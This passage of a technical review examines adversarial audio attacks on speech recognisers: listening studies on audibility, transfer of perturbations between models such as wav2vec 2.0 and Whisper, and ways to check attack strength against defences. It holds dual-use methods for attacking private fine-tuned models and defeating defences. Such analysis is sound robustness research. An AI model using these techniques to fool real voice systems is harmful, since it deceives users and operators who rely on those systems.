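Qin and colleagues tested how masking affects the attack's success in simulated rooms. Neither their masked examples nor Carlini and Wagner's examples ever produced the target transcription when they weren't optimised for such rooms. Perturbations that were optimised for them succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, or 50% with masking added. The researchers then repeated the listening experiments.

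| Result | Room attack without masking | Room attack with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 100% | 83% |
| Picked the clean recording as more natural | 97% | 89% |
| Said that it differed from the clean recording | 95% | 71% |

Masking still made a measurable difference, but most people heard the noise even without a comparison. Only 6% of responses reported noise in the clean recordings, compared with 19% in the first study. Qin and colleagues attribute this drop to contrast, since obviously noisy recordings make ordinary ones sound cleaner. The percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, although the gap between 23% and 83% is probably far too large for contrast alone to explain.

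These examples did not yet work reliably outside the simulation. Other researchers have reported success with real loudspeakers, but with less evidence about audibility. *Imperio* (2019) describes playback attacks on a hybrid recogniser that succeeded both with and without masking. Szurley and Kolter played the speech and the perturbation from separate loudspeakers, and DeepSpeech with a language model returned the exact target in three of four trials. They call their attacks virtually imperceptible, but their PESQ scores come from files made for direct input, not from the versions they played. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) handles masking and room effects together from the start of the search, whereas most methods first find a working perturbation and then refine it.

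The perturbation was still audible in a playback attack on wav2vec 2.0 that Protopopov published in March 2026. Without masking, none of ten playbacks produced the exact target, and the average WER against it was 44%. With a masking weight of 0.15, four of ten succeeded and the WER was 9%. The perturbation became less noticeable, but people still heard it as noise. Each increase in the weight required many more iterations, and Protopopov stopped before reaching a level he could call imperceptible.

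He had expected masking to reduce the success rate, but the rate rose. Longer optimisation may explain this. The search increased the masking weight only after the perturbation had worked in every simulated room, so the masked version went through many more rounds of optimisation. It took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with one hour for the unmasked version. Running the unmasked attack for 11.5 hours would show whether masking itself helped.

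### Plausible instead of imperceptible

According to Travers and colleagues, nobody can verify that a perturbation is imperceptible in general. A proof would have to cover listeners with different training and hearing, different equipment and volumes, and every kind of background noise. They noticed that their own ability to hear perturbations varied with the volume and how well they concentrated.

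They also argue that an attacker's audio only needs to be plausible, not imperceptible. Audio is plausible if people who know what to look for would believe it came from an ordinary source, such as a noisy telephone line. Any imperceptible perturbation of an ordinary recording meets this standard, but a recording with clearly audible noise can meet it too. Plausibility depends on the setting. A song would be suspicious in a bank's voice-authentication system, but not as background music in a recorded conversation.

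To test the idea, they asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate recordings as normal, abnormal or unsure. The attacks were again on speaker identification, but listeners face the same question. Participants first heard six examples with the expected answers, then rated 30 recordings. Three of these were plain tones, and the researchers rejected anyone who called a tone normal, admitted to answering at random or could not hear the audio. They accepted 119 of 150 submissions. The table shows the share of ratings that were abnormal and, where the researchers reported it, the largest change to any sample.

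| Recording | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech, chosen at random | 30% |
| Ordinary speech, chosen for being noisy | 46% |
| PGD on the classification loss, 0.1 | about 49% |
| PGD with an added spectrogram term, 0.1 | 62% |
| Feature matching, 0.1 | 76% |
| A command hidden in a song | 94% |
| A loud inserted tone | 94% |

(The 49% follows from the reported shares of normal and unsure ratings.) The two versions of PGD did much better when the limit was 0.001. Participants rated their audio normal almost as often as clean speech (within 4.75 percentage points) and at least 13.74 points more often than randomly chosen speech. Feature matching was again the least plausible of the three.

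The study supports the claim that people tolerate audible noise on a voice recording. It also shows that an attack can sound implausible even if nobody understands the hidden command, since almost everyone flagged the song. The favourable ratings at the small limit are less convincing. Travers and colleagues chose fairly clean recordings to build the attacks from, while the random sample of ordinary speech could include noisy ones. An attack could therefore sound more normal than average speech because its source did. All participants also heard the recordings in the same order, so an early noisy recording could have influenced everyone's later ratings in the same way.

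About half the ratings for PGD at the larger limit were "normal", which is odd. If every sample of the perturbation were at a limit of 0.1, the noise would be 6 decibels louder than speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. Perhaps the perturbations stayed well below the limit, or the participants rated almost any recording with a voice in it as normal. The SNRs of the recordings they heard would show which explanation is right.

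The objection to imperceptibility is valid against claims that a perturbation is inaudible to everyone under all conditions. Researchers can still measure how often a specified group of listeners hears a difference under specified conditions, and they need this measurement to compare two attacks. Plausibility raises a similar problem because it also varies with the listener's training and the application.

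### What a sound listening test needs

Listeners must first be asked a question that matches the claim. Having them type out the words tests comprehension, having them compare two recordings tests whether they can hear a difference, and having them rate a single recording as normal or abnormal tests whether it sounds plausible. An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the masked recordings of Qin and colleagues did.

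The strictest practical test of whether a perturbation is inaudible lets people compare the attacked recording with the original as often as they like. Some pairs should be identical, because people report differences that don't exist, as they did for 15% of identical pairs in the experiment on Lingvo. Others should contain an obvious perturbation, to identify participants who aren't listening or whose equipment is too poor. The order should be different for each participant. Giving mild and severe attacks to separate groups also helps, because noisy examples change how people judge clean ones.

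Travers and colleagues accept online listening studies to support claims of plausibility, but hold that claims of imperceptibility require a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. Studies should also fix and report the playback level, because the masking calculation assumes one. A test at low volume on laptop speakers could make an audible perturbation seem inaudible.

The number of judgements determines how small an effect the test can rule out. With 100 two-way choices, the 95% margin of error around 50% is about 10 percentage points. A result of 58% would therefore not differ significantly from guessing, although people who heard the perturbation in 16% of comparisons and guessed in the rest would average 58%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 independent choices, and more in practice, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers should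 also decide in advance how close to 50% counts as inaudible, since failing to find a significant difference is not evidence that none exists.

The listening test should use a random sample of the successful attacks, with the success rate, SNR and peak measure reported for the same set. Otherwise, an attack could seem quieter only because someone picked its best-sounding examples, or because it succeeded only on recordings that needed little noise.

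## Does a perturbation made on one model work on another?

A perturbation computed on one recogniser often ruins the transcripts of another if both models started from the same pretrained encoder. Between less closely related recognisers, the damage varies from almost none to severe, and the second model rarely outputs the transcript the attacker chose. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects some models much better than others.

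### Copies that differ only in their random seed

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *The Faults in our ASRs*, tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured it. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech with the same data and settings, varying only the random seed. They picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make a surrogate copy output each of 11 phrases, such as "open the door". This gave 17,243 examples that worked on the surrogate. None of them made another copy output the phrase, or even rank it among its ten most probable transcripts. Transfer also failed between copies trained with the same seed.

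PGD, with the largest change limited to 5%, also failed in all 239,968 attempts. (That total leaves out one of the nine phrases; the counts for all nine add up to 304,261.) There is less independent evidence than these counts suggest, because one search can yield many similar examples. The Carlini-Wagner test covered at most 1,078 recording-phrase pairs. Even 1,078 independent failures would put the true success rate below about 0.3%, so the conclusion holds for these models.

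Some perturbations did transfer when the target was the transcript that the model ranked second most likely, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". The success rate was 6.5% for quiet perturbations and 40% for louder ones transcribed with higher confidence. For the third most likely transcript, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

Abdullah and colleagues blame the graphics cards used in training, which don't repeat a calculation exactly, so even copies trained with the same seed end up different. This explains why the copies differ, but not why such small differences affect transfer so much. Separately trained image classifiers also differ, yet perturbations often transfer between them.

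A linear estimate shows what has to carry over. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the surrogate and g′ the gradient on the other model. A sign step of size ε computed on the surrogate changes the other model's loss by about

ε · Σ g′ᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

A step computed on the other model would change that model's objective by ε · Σ |g′ᵢ|. If the two models' gradients have the same sign on samples that make up 60% of this sum, the surrogate's step achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of that change. At 50% agreement, it achieves none. An untargeted attack can use a small effect, but a targeted attack needs one large enough to make the target phrase score higher than every alternative.

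*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the robustness of the perturbation may matter more than similarity between models, and that the failed examples may have fitted DeepSpeech too closely. Its evidence includes CommanderSong, an attack hidden in music, whose designers added random noise during the search. Their examples transferred from an open Kaldi model to a commercial recogniser, although the designers did not try to keep the perturbation small. The PGD examples that failed to transfer all had a confidence above 0.9 on the surrogate. This doesn't refute the argument, because a transcript can be very probable on one model and still depend on details that another model lacks.

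### Models that share an encoder

Olivier and Raj found an exception in their 2022 comparison of architectures. They attacked two versions of wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder on 960 and 100 hours of transcribed speech. Untargeted PGD perturbations made on either version ruined most of the other's transcripts at an SNR of 25 decibels. The table also includes the separately pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Large and two pairs of models without self-supervised pretraining, which uses untranscribed speech.

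| Surrogate | Model tested | WER without attack | WER after PGD | WER against target, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 h | wav2vec 2.0 Base, 100 h | 6.3% | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 100 h | wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 h | 3.5% | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 h | wav2vec 2.0 Large | 2.9% | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 h | 3.5% | 37.5% | 62.7% |
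| LSTM CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| Transformer CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |

The two Base versions probably have similar gradients, because fine-tuning starts from the same weights. But shared weights can't fully explain the transfer, since perturbations made on Large also pushed Base part of the way towards the target.

Olivier and Raj also made perturbations by displacing the features of the pretrained Base encoder and tried them on all seven recognisers. At 20 decibels, the WER rose to 96% on the 960-hour version and 82% on the 100-hour version. An attacker can therefore ruin a private recogniser's transcripts using only the public encoder it was built from.

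The same perturbations barely affected wav2vec 2.0 Large, whose WER was 10%. The four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining had WERs from 8% to 23%. Ordinary PGD had raised Large's WER to 46% with less noise, so the feature objective transferred less widely than the recognition loss. One possible reason is that maximising displacement selects the directions one encoder amplifies most, and a separately trained encoder may amplify others. But the feature attack ran for 500 steps instead of 100 and limited the perturbation's largest value instead of its energy. Running both objectives on the same surrogate with the same settings would show whether the objective was responsible.

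### Chosen transcripts and self-supervised pretraining

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, then designed a targeted attack intended to transfer between models. They computed 85 perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT-Large together, minimising the sum of the two losses to avoid overfitting to either model. Each search ran for 10,000 steps with a fixed limit of 0.015 per sample, which gave an average SNR of 30 decibels. From each search they kept the perturbation with the lowest loss on a third model, Data2Vec Base, which was not used to compute the gradients.

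They define targeted success as one minus the WER against the target, so a rate of 80% means a target WER of 20%, not that 80% of transcripts matched exactly. The last column caps each recording's WER at 100%.

| Models not used in the search | Targeted success | WER against true text |
|---|---|---|
| Six models pretrained on LibriSpeech or Libri-Light | 50–81% | 100% |
| WavLM Base, pretrained on Libri-Light and two other collections | 22% | 100% |
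| wav2vec 2.0 Large, pretrained on Common Voice | 20% | 100% |
| Four models without self-supervised pretraining | 6–7.5% | 63–91% |

The surrogates were pretrained on Libri-Light, a large collection of read audiobooks like LibriSpeech, so similar data seems to help perturbations transfer. WavLM complicates this explanation because it was also pretrained on Libri-Light, but its pretraining included removing noise, which may have made it harder to control.

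The perturbations failed to produce the chosen sentence on the last four models but still made most of their output wrong. Olivier and colleagues say that these models partially resisted the untargeted attack, but this overstates their resistance, because three of them had a WER below 4% on clean speech.

A second experiment isolated the effect of pretraining. Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed speech, but these made far more errors than the pretrained versions, which could have confounded the comparison. They therefore added a pretrained model fine-tuned on only ten hours, whose WER of 11.1% was close to the 11.3% of the Base model trained from scratch. Perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 Large had a character-level success rate of 43% on this pretrained model and 7% on the Base model trained from scratch.

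Models trained from scratch were also poor surrogates. Perturbations made on them scored 2% to 4% on pretrained models and 19% to 23% on other models trained from scratch. Two unrelated sentences score about 15% to 20% on this measure, so the higher figures are close to chance. It is unclear why the lower figures fall below chance, and small differences at the low end of the scale mean little.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads different models to share more features. Speech is redundant, and a model trained only to transcribe it can rely on any sufficient set of cues, so two such models may learn different ones. Pretraining a model to predict masked stretches of the input requires a much fuller description of the sound, which should leave less room for models to differ. This overlap would help targeted attacks most, because they depend on many features at once.

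The evidence for this explanation is indirect. On an image classifier with ten labels, a perturbation that forced one chosen label transferred more than 30% of the time. When it also had to put further labels in a chosen order, transfer fell towards the 10% expected by chance, although success on the surrogate stayed above 95%. In speech, Olivier and colleagues tested five small recognisers trained on LibriSpeech with an easy target, the correct transcript with "But" added at the start. The attack transferred 18% of the time on average. Both results show that exact targets transfer less well, but neither measures whether pretraining increases the overlap. Measuring how often the gradient signs agree, for pairs of models with and without pretraining, would be a more direct test.

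Transfer also depended on leaving dropout on during the search. Dropout randomly disables parts of the surrogate at each step, so the perturbation had to work on many slightly different versions of it. Without dropout, the attack converged faster on the surrogate but lost its effect on other models, which supports the argument that the DeepSpeech examples had fitted their surrogate too closely. Even with dropout, the perturbations did not transfer to models without self-supervised pretraining, so the similarity between models also matters.

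### Public models and their private copies

Organisations often fine-tune a public recogniser and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues made perturbations on public models and applied them to such fine-tuned copies, without querying the copies. Average WER rose from 16% to 88% for the two Whisper models and from 17% to 97% for the two CTC models. Perturbations can therefore transfer to a Whisper model, at least when they are made on the model it was fine-tuned from.

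On the public models, the same perturbations gave average WERs of 146% for Whisper and 126% for CTC. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the errors, but the fine-tuned models still got most words wrong. Nafez and colleagues report that models remained vulnerable even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

They also developed a defence, TransferBreaker, that includes perturbations made on the public model in the fine-tuning data. On six defended copies in Polish and Portuguese, such perturbations gave WERs of only 17% to 33%. But when they made the perturbations on a surrogate trained with the same defence on other data, the WERs rose to between 37% and 49%. An attacker could therefore build a more effective surrogate without the private model's weights or training data.

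### Perturbations from a trained generator

Xie and colleagues also tested transfer with Semantic Gambit, their June 2026 attack in which a trained network generates the perturbations. The network has about 7.3 million parameters and used wav2vec 2.0 Large as its surrogate. It receives MFCCs from the first one to four seconds of a recording and the surrogate's transcript of that opening, extended by up to 15 tokens predicted by the language model Llama 3 8B. It then produces a perturbation, scaled to an SNR of 20 decibels, for a later three-second stretch.

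For the transfer tests, they changed only the recogniser that wrote the final transcript. They also trained a second generator on HuBERT-Large. The table gives WERs for perturbations that started immediately after the opening. Without an attack, the WER was about 2% for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and 4% for Whisper-small.

| Length of opening | Made on wav2vec 2.0, tested on wav2vec 2.0 | On HuBERT | On Whisper-small | Made on HuBERT, tested on HuBERT | On wav2vec 2.0 |
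|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 35.6% | 19.1% | 4.9% | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| 2 s | 32.7% | 19.0% | 4.5% | 25.2% | 3.9% |
| 3 s | 22.7% | 11.6% | 4.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| 4 s | 20.6% | 9.1% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 6.7% |

Much of the transfer to HuBERT did not depend on the recording. A single fixed perturbation, also trained on wav2vec 2.0, gave an average WER of 8.5% on HuBERT across 12 combinations of opening length and delay, while Semantic Gambit gave 11.3%. HuBERT's WER without an attack was 2%, so the fixed perturbation added about 70% as many errors as Semantic Gambit did.

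Transfer was weaker from HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that wav2vec 2.0's pretraining produces features whose weaknesses are more widely shared. In Olivier and colleagues' targeted tests, however, HuBERT-Large was the best surrogate by a wide margin. Its perturbations had a character-level success rate of 72% on wav2vec 2.0 Large, compared with 49% in the opposite direction. The asymmetry therefore seems to depend on the attack, and pretraining method alone is unlikely to explain it.

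Transfer to Whisper-small failed almost completely. Xie and colleagues tried four variants, including the generator trained on HuBERT, the fixed perturbation, and a generator that received a transcript of the attacked stretch instead of a prediction. With every variant, Whisper's WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its ordinary level. In all 48 tests, the median WER within the attacked stretch was zero.

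They attribute this to Whisper's architecture, citing its decoder, its use of log-mel input rather than the raw waveform that the CTC models receive, and its encoder's access to clean speech on both sides of the attacked stretch. Whisper's much larger transcribed training set is another possible cause, and the experiment can't separate these factors.

A decoder alone does not block perturbations made on CTC models. Olivier and colleagues tested four models without self-supervised pretraining. Two of them, Speech2Text and the SpeechBrain Transformer, are encoder-decoder models, and their WERs reached 63% and 91%. These perturbations were quieter than Semantic Gambit's, but they covered the whole recording and came from a long search on two surrogates. Semantic Gambit's perturbations were much weaker even on their own surrogate. The failure on Whisper-small is therefore good evidence about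 this type of attack, but it doesn't rule out that other perturbations made on CTC models could work. Running Whisper on the altered recordings that Olivier and colleagues published would be an easy further test.

### Changing features and resynthesising the speech

Liao and colleagues tried the opposite direction, from Whisper to CTC models, with their attack that resynthesises speech from altered features. The encoder E is WavLM-Large and the vocoder V is a HiFi-GAN network, so a change r to the features gives the audio:

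x′ = V(E(x) + r), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

The attack adjusts r over 50 steps to raise the recognition loss on Whisper-small, using gradients passed back through the recogniser and the vocoder. One penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring feature vectors, and another discourages excess energy above 6,000 hertz.

The resulting audio gave a WER of 39.8% on a HuBERT CTC model and 42.1% on a wav2vec 2.0 CTC model. Ordinary waveform attacks made on Whisper-small mostly left these models' accuracy close to normal. Liao and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the features represent speech sounds that many recognisers use, whereas changes to individual samples can depend on details of the surrogate.

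Their results are consistent with this, but the choice of WavLM may also have helped the attack transfer. WavLM is closely related to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and the attack changes the audio only through WavLM's features. Whisper-small supplied the loss, so the attack in effect used two models, one of them similar to the models it later fooled. Repeating the attack with an encoder unrelated to the CTC models would show how much of the transfer came from that similarity.

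The gap was even larger on a version of Whisper-small given adversarial training, which adds attacked recordings to the training data. The table compares four attacks by WER.

| Attack, computed on undefended Whisper-small | Undefended Whisper-small | Adversarially trained Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7% | 16.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% |
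| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 71.3% |

### What the 71% and the 9% measure

Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended model, so the last column measures transfer. The 9% for PGD therefore doesn't show how well the defended model would withstand PGD that used its own gradients, which could do considerably more damage. Even among the transferred attacks, VMI-FGSM reached 30%, more than three times the figure for PGD.

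Transferred waveform attacks were also more effective in Nafez and colleagues' experiments. Perturbations made on the public models gave an average WER of 43% on copies with standard adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 20% without an attack. The figures aren't directly comparable because the languages, recordings and version of PGD were different, but they show that a transferred attack can still cause more than a few extra errors after adversarial training.

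The attacks in the table also had different limits. PGD could change each sample by at most 0.02, while the feature-vocoder attack had no limit on the waveform. A vocoder can produce speech that sounds similar but has quite different sample values. For example, a pure tone delayed by a quarter of a cycle sounds the same, but its difference from the original is 1.4 times as large as the tone itself, an SNR of −3 decibels. The resynthesised audio may therefore lie far outside the range of perturbations that the adversarial training covered. If so, the 71% shows that robustness to small waveform changes doesn't extend to this kind of change, but it doesn't show that the defence fails against the small changes it was designed to resist.

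Liao and colleagues acknowledge that one can't match the budgets exactly. They instead tuned each attack for the highest WER on Whisper-small, rejecting any settings that scored below 2.5 on one of three automatic measures of speech quality. This approach is reasonable. The feature-vocoder attack scored higher than PGD on all three measures. In a small listening study, ten volunteers judged 86% of the feature-vocoder recordings indistinguishable from the originals, and their transcripts of the altered speech had a WER of only 5.5%.

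However, PGD might have reached a higher WER with a larger limit while meeting the same quality standard. The limit selected in tuning, 0.02, was the largest tried, and PGD's lowest quality score was still 2.76.

The comparison also needs a control for resynthesis, because a vocoder can introduce errors even when the features are unchanged. The closest is a run without the recognition loss, which gave a WER of 6.6%, compared with 4.8% for the original recordings. Resynthesis therefore probably explains little of the 75% on undefended Whisper-small. That run is not quite a clean control, since the two penalties could still change the features.

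The control is more important for the other models because HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and the adversarially trained model may be more sensitive to vocoder artefacts than Whisper. Passing each recording through WavLM and the vocoder with r = 0 would give a baseline WER for each model, to be subtracted from its WER under attack. Repeating this with a random r of the same size as the attack's would then show how many of the remaining errors come from the optimisation and how many would come from any disturbance of that size.

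## How can one tell a robust model from a weak attack?

An attack gives only a lower limit on how badly a model can fail. If PGD finds a perturbation that raises the WER to 60%, the worst perturbation within the budget does at least that much damage. If PGD raises it only to 10%, perhaps no permitted perturbation does much more damage, or perhaps PGD missed the ones that do, and one can't tell which from the WER alone.

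PGD can miss adversarial examples because a model's gradients are useless, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 0.004 before recognition. Most tiny changes to a sample leave its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. The model is still not robust. For example, a sample of 0.0055 rounds to 0.004, but adding 0.001 makes it round to 0.008, so rounding makes the change four times larger.

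Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that such obfuscated gradients had misled the designers of many defences for image classifiers. Three years later, Olivier and Raj reviewed the field and wrote that stronger or adaptive attacks had broken the vast majority of proposed defences.

### Checks on the attack

The easiest check is to run PGD for longer and from several random starts, keeping the highest WER for each recording. If the WER keeps rising, the attack had not finished. If it levels off, the model is not necessarily robust, because the WER also levels off when the attack follows a bad gradient. In the rounding example, 5,000 steps raise the WER no more than 50 steps do.

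A very large budget should break any model. The perturbation δ = −x cancels the recording completely, leaving only silence to transcribe, so the worst-case WER is about 100% at any budget that allows it. This perturbation has an SNR of 0 decibels, and if the budget limits the largest change to any sample, ε must be at least the recording's peak amplitude. If PGD reaches a WER of only 40% at such a budget, the search has failed. One should therefore plot the WER against the budget until it reaches 100%, even if the largest budgets have no practical interest.

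A white-box attack should also do at least as much damage as a transferred or gradient-free attack with the same budget. The white-box attacker could have used the other attack's perturbation, so a worse result means that the search missed a stronger perturbation within the budget. Random noise is the simplest comparison, but beating it is only weak evidence that an attack is strong. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, ran 100 steps of PGD on two undefended recognisers and, as a control, added uniform noise with the same limits.

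| Largest change, ε | Whisper base, noise | Whisper base, PGD | wav2vec 2.0 Base, noise | wav2vec 2.0 Base, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

Prescott and colleagues conclude that PGD is a strong attack on the undefended recognisers, which is convincing for Whisper but doubtful for wav2vec 2.0. They scaled each recording to a peak of 1, so speech with a crest factor of 20 decibels would have a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, and ε = 0.005 would keep the SNR at 26 decibels or more. In Olivier and Raj's 2022 comparison of architectures, perturbations at 25 decibels raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 Base model to 84%, even though they were computed on a different version of the model. The permitted perturbations differ, because Prescott and colleagues limited the largest change,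 whereas Olivier and Raj limited the energy. But the gap between the white-box WER of 17% in the first study and the transferred WER of 84% in the second suggests that the white-box search stopped far short of the maximum.

Finally, one should try more than one objective. PGD may maximize its objective without causing many word errors, so withstanding the recognition loss alone does not show that a model is robust. A feature-space objective is a useful second choice, as the WavLM results showed.

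### The PGD baseline in Semantic Gambit

A white-box attack should outperform weaker ones, but the results in Semantic Gambit fail this check. Its trained network, which receives only the opening of the recording, beat PGD, which had the whole recording. Xie and colleagues had included PGD as an upper bound for gradient-based attacks. The table gives the WER on wav2vec 2.0 Large when the perturbation starts right after the opening. All methods perturbed the same three-second stretch at an SNR of 20 dB.

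| Length of opening | Semantic Gambit | Same network without text | One fixed perturbation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 35.6% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 s | 32.7% | 12.6% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 s | 22.7% | 14.8% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| 4 s | 20.6% | 19.9% | 10.1% | 12.2% |

Across all 12 combinations of opening length and delay, Semantic Gambit beat PGD in 11, and the network without text beat PGD in eight. Even a single perturbation that ignored the recording beat PGD in three. A lucky training run can't explain this, because three other network designs also beat PGD with a one-second opening, reaching between 22% and 28%.

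One explanation is that PGD was badly run. Appendix B of the paper lists 40 steps of 0.2ε, using the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign, and mentions no restarts. Together the steps could cover eight times the radius of the budget, which is enough to reach the edge, but the perturbation may have converged poorly there. At the edge, each step can turn the perturbation by up to 11 degrees, which is coarse for a search over 48,000 samples. Xie and colleagues took the settings from earlier work and report no search over step sizes.

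The other explanation is that PGD did raise the CTC loss, but the loss was a poor proxy for WER. Unlike sign steps, the steps in Appendix B keep the gradient's proportions, so most of the energy may go to letters that are already wrong, where the CTC gradient is largest. The network can't specialise like this, because it has to raise the loss on 28,539 training recordings without knowing exactly what comes next, so it may tend towards a general disturbance that affects many words.

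Its results on Common Voice fit this account. The network trained on LibriSpeech raised the median WER there by 155 to 183 percentage points, and a rise of more than 100 points means that many of the errors were inserted words. A perturbation that makes the recogniser output a stream of fragments would raise WER a great deal but the loss only modestly.

A badly run search is probably at least part of the cause. Olivier and Raj (2022) showed that PGD can ruin wav2vec 2.0 transcripts with less noise, so the recognition loss can work as an objective on these models. But their perturbations covered the whole recording, and the comparison doesn't rule out the second explanation.

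Comparing the final CTC losses of the network and PGD would distinguish between the two explanations. During the last 1,500 training steps, the network's loss, presumably averaged over characters, varied between about 0.2 and 2.5, but Xie and colleagues give no figure for PGD. One could also start PGD from the network's perturbation. If the loss then rose while the WER fell, that would be direct evidence against the objective.

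Until someone runs these tests, we can't treat PGD's 17% as an upper limit, and beating it doesn't show that predicted words make up for unheard speech. The comparison with the text-free network is better evidence for the value of the text, but it is mixed. With a one-second opening, a network given the recogniser's own transcript of the attacked stretch reached only 23.5%, less than the network given predicted text.

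### Taking gradients through a defence

Testing a defence that alters the audio before recognition requires an adaptive attack, which computes its gradient through the defence and the recogniser together. This is straightforward if the defence is differentiable. A low-pass filter, for instance, is linear, so gradients can be computed through it exactly, and PGD puts the perturbation in the frequencies the filter keeps.

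Rounding and similar steps have zero derivative, so the attacker needs a substitute, usually the straight-through estimator. The attacker runs the real defence C on the audio, computes the gradient of the loss at C(x + δ), and then treats C as the identity function, with derivative 1. This works if the output of C stays close to its input. In the rounding example, PGD can then move the sample upwards until the rounded value jumps.

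Random defences cause a different problem, because each gradient depends on the random draw. The remedy, called expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over K draws:

g = (1/K) · Σ ∇L(C_k(x + δ), y)

Suppose the true average derivative for one sample is 0.1, and single estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a single estimate has the right sign about 60% of the time. The average of 16 estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1 and has the right sign about 84% of the time, but each step then requires 16 passes through the recogniser.

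A poor substitute gradient can make a defence look robust even under an attack described as adaptive. Prescott and colleagues tested this on neural audio codecs, networks that compress speech by replacing its features with entries from fixed lists called codebooks. The first codebook gives a rough match, and each later one encodes the remaining error. Choosing the nearest entry, like rounding, has a zero derivative, so a gradient attack needs a substitute. One such substitute, the straight-through estimator, ignores which entries are nearby.

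Their alternative, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the nearest entry e during the search with a weighted average of all entries. The weights are proportional to exp(−‖r − e‖²/τ), where r is the feature vector and a smaller τ gives the nearest entry more weight. For a codebook with entries 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, a feature of 0.40 gives an average of 0.12, and a feature of 0.45 gives 0.27. The real codec outputs 0 for both, but the attacker can see from the average that the feature is approaching 0.5, where the output jumps to 1. The attack lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1 as it runs, and the final test uses the real codec.

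The choice of gradient changed how robust the codecs appeared. When PGD ignored the codec, a medium number of codebooks gave the lowest WER, apparently because few codebooks damaged the speech and many preserved the perturbation. SoftVQ-PGD, which used a better gradient, largely removed this advantage, showing that the straight-through attack had made the codecs look more robust than they were. Small trials of the straight-through attack with other numbers of iterations and random draws had not revealed this, because the overall pattern stayed the same.

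### Adversarial training

The standard version of adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

minimise over θ: average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each batch of recordings, PGD searches for δ using the current weights, and the optimiser then changes the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. With K steps of PGD, an update takes about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

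Liao and colleagues tested four kinds of adversarial training on Whisper-small, named after cross-entropy, decoding trajectories, dynamic margin weighting and translation invariance. The transfer results above came from the first. The other three gave similar results, with WERs of 8% to 10% under PGD and 31% to 39% under VMI-FGSM. Every attack, including the resynthesised speech, was generated using the undefended model, so none was adaptive. An adaptive test would run PGD on the defended model's weights, which is possible because an adversarially trained recogniser is still differentiable.

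TransferBreaker, from October 2026, deliberately aims at less than full white-box robustness. Nafez and colleagues argue that an attacker who has only the public model will use perturbations that work on it, so the private copy should train on those. They support this with a linear estimate. For a small ε, the two kinds of training minimise approximately

standard: L + ε · ‖∇L‖_q

public-model perturbations: L + ε · (∇L · u)

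where ∇L is the private model's gradient, u is the direction that raises the public model's loss fastest, and ‖·‖_q is the measure of gradient size that matches the budget. The standard penalty covers the private model's most sensitive direction, whatever that is. The other covers only u. Under an energy limit, if u = (1, 0) and the private model's gradient is (0, 5), the second penalty is zero, yet an attacker with the private model's gradients could raise the loss by 5ε.

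TransferBreaker therefore also trains on perturbations that combine gradients from both models. It penalises the squared distance between the private model's features on attacked audio and the public model's features on clean audio, which is close to the quantity that a displacement attack maximises. Across four models and three languages, the full method reduced the average WER under public-model attacks from 92.6% to 27.8%.

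The attack from a defended surrogate raised the error rates again. It is adaptive for an attacker without the private weights, but it doesn't measure the worst case for one who has them. Feature displacement on the defended model would be an especially useful white-box test, because the training penalty covers only the perturbations generated during training.

### Adding noise and voting on the words

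Randomised smoothing adds fresh random noise to several copies of a recording and combines the recogniser's transcripts. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, the clean and attacked recordings are hard to tell apart once the noise is added, so their transcripts should be similar.

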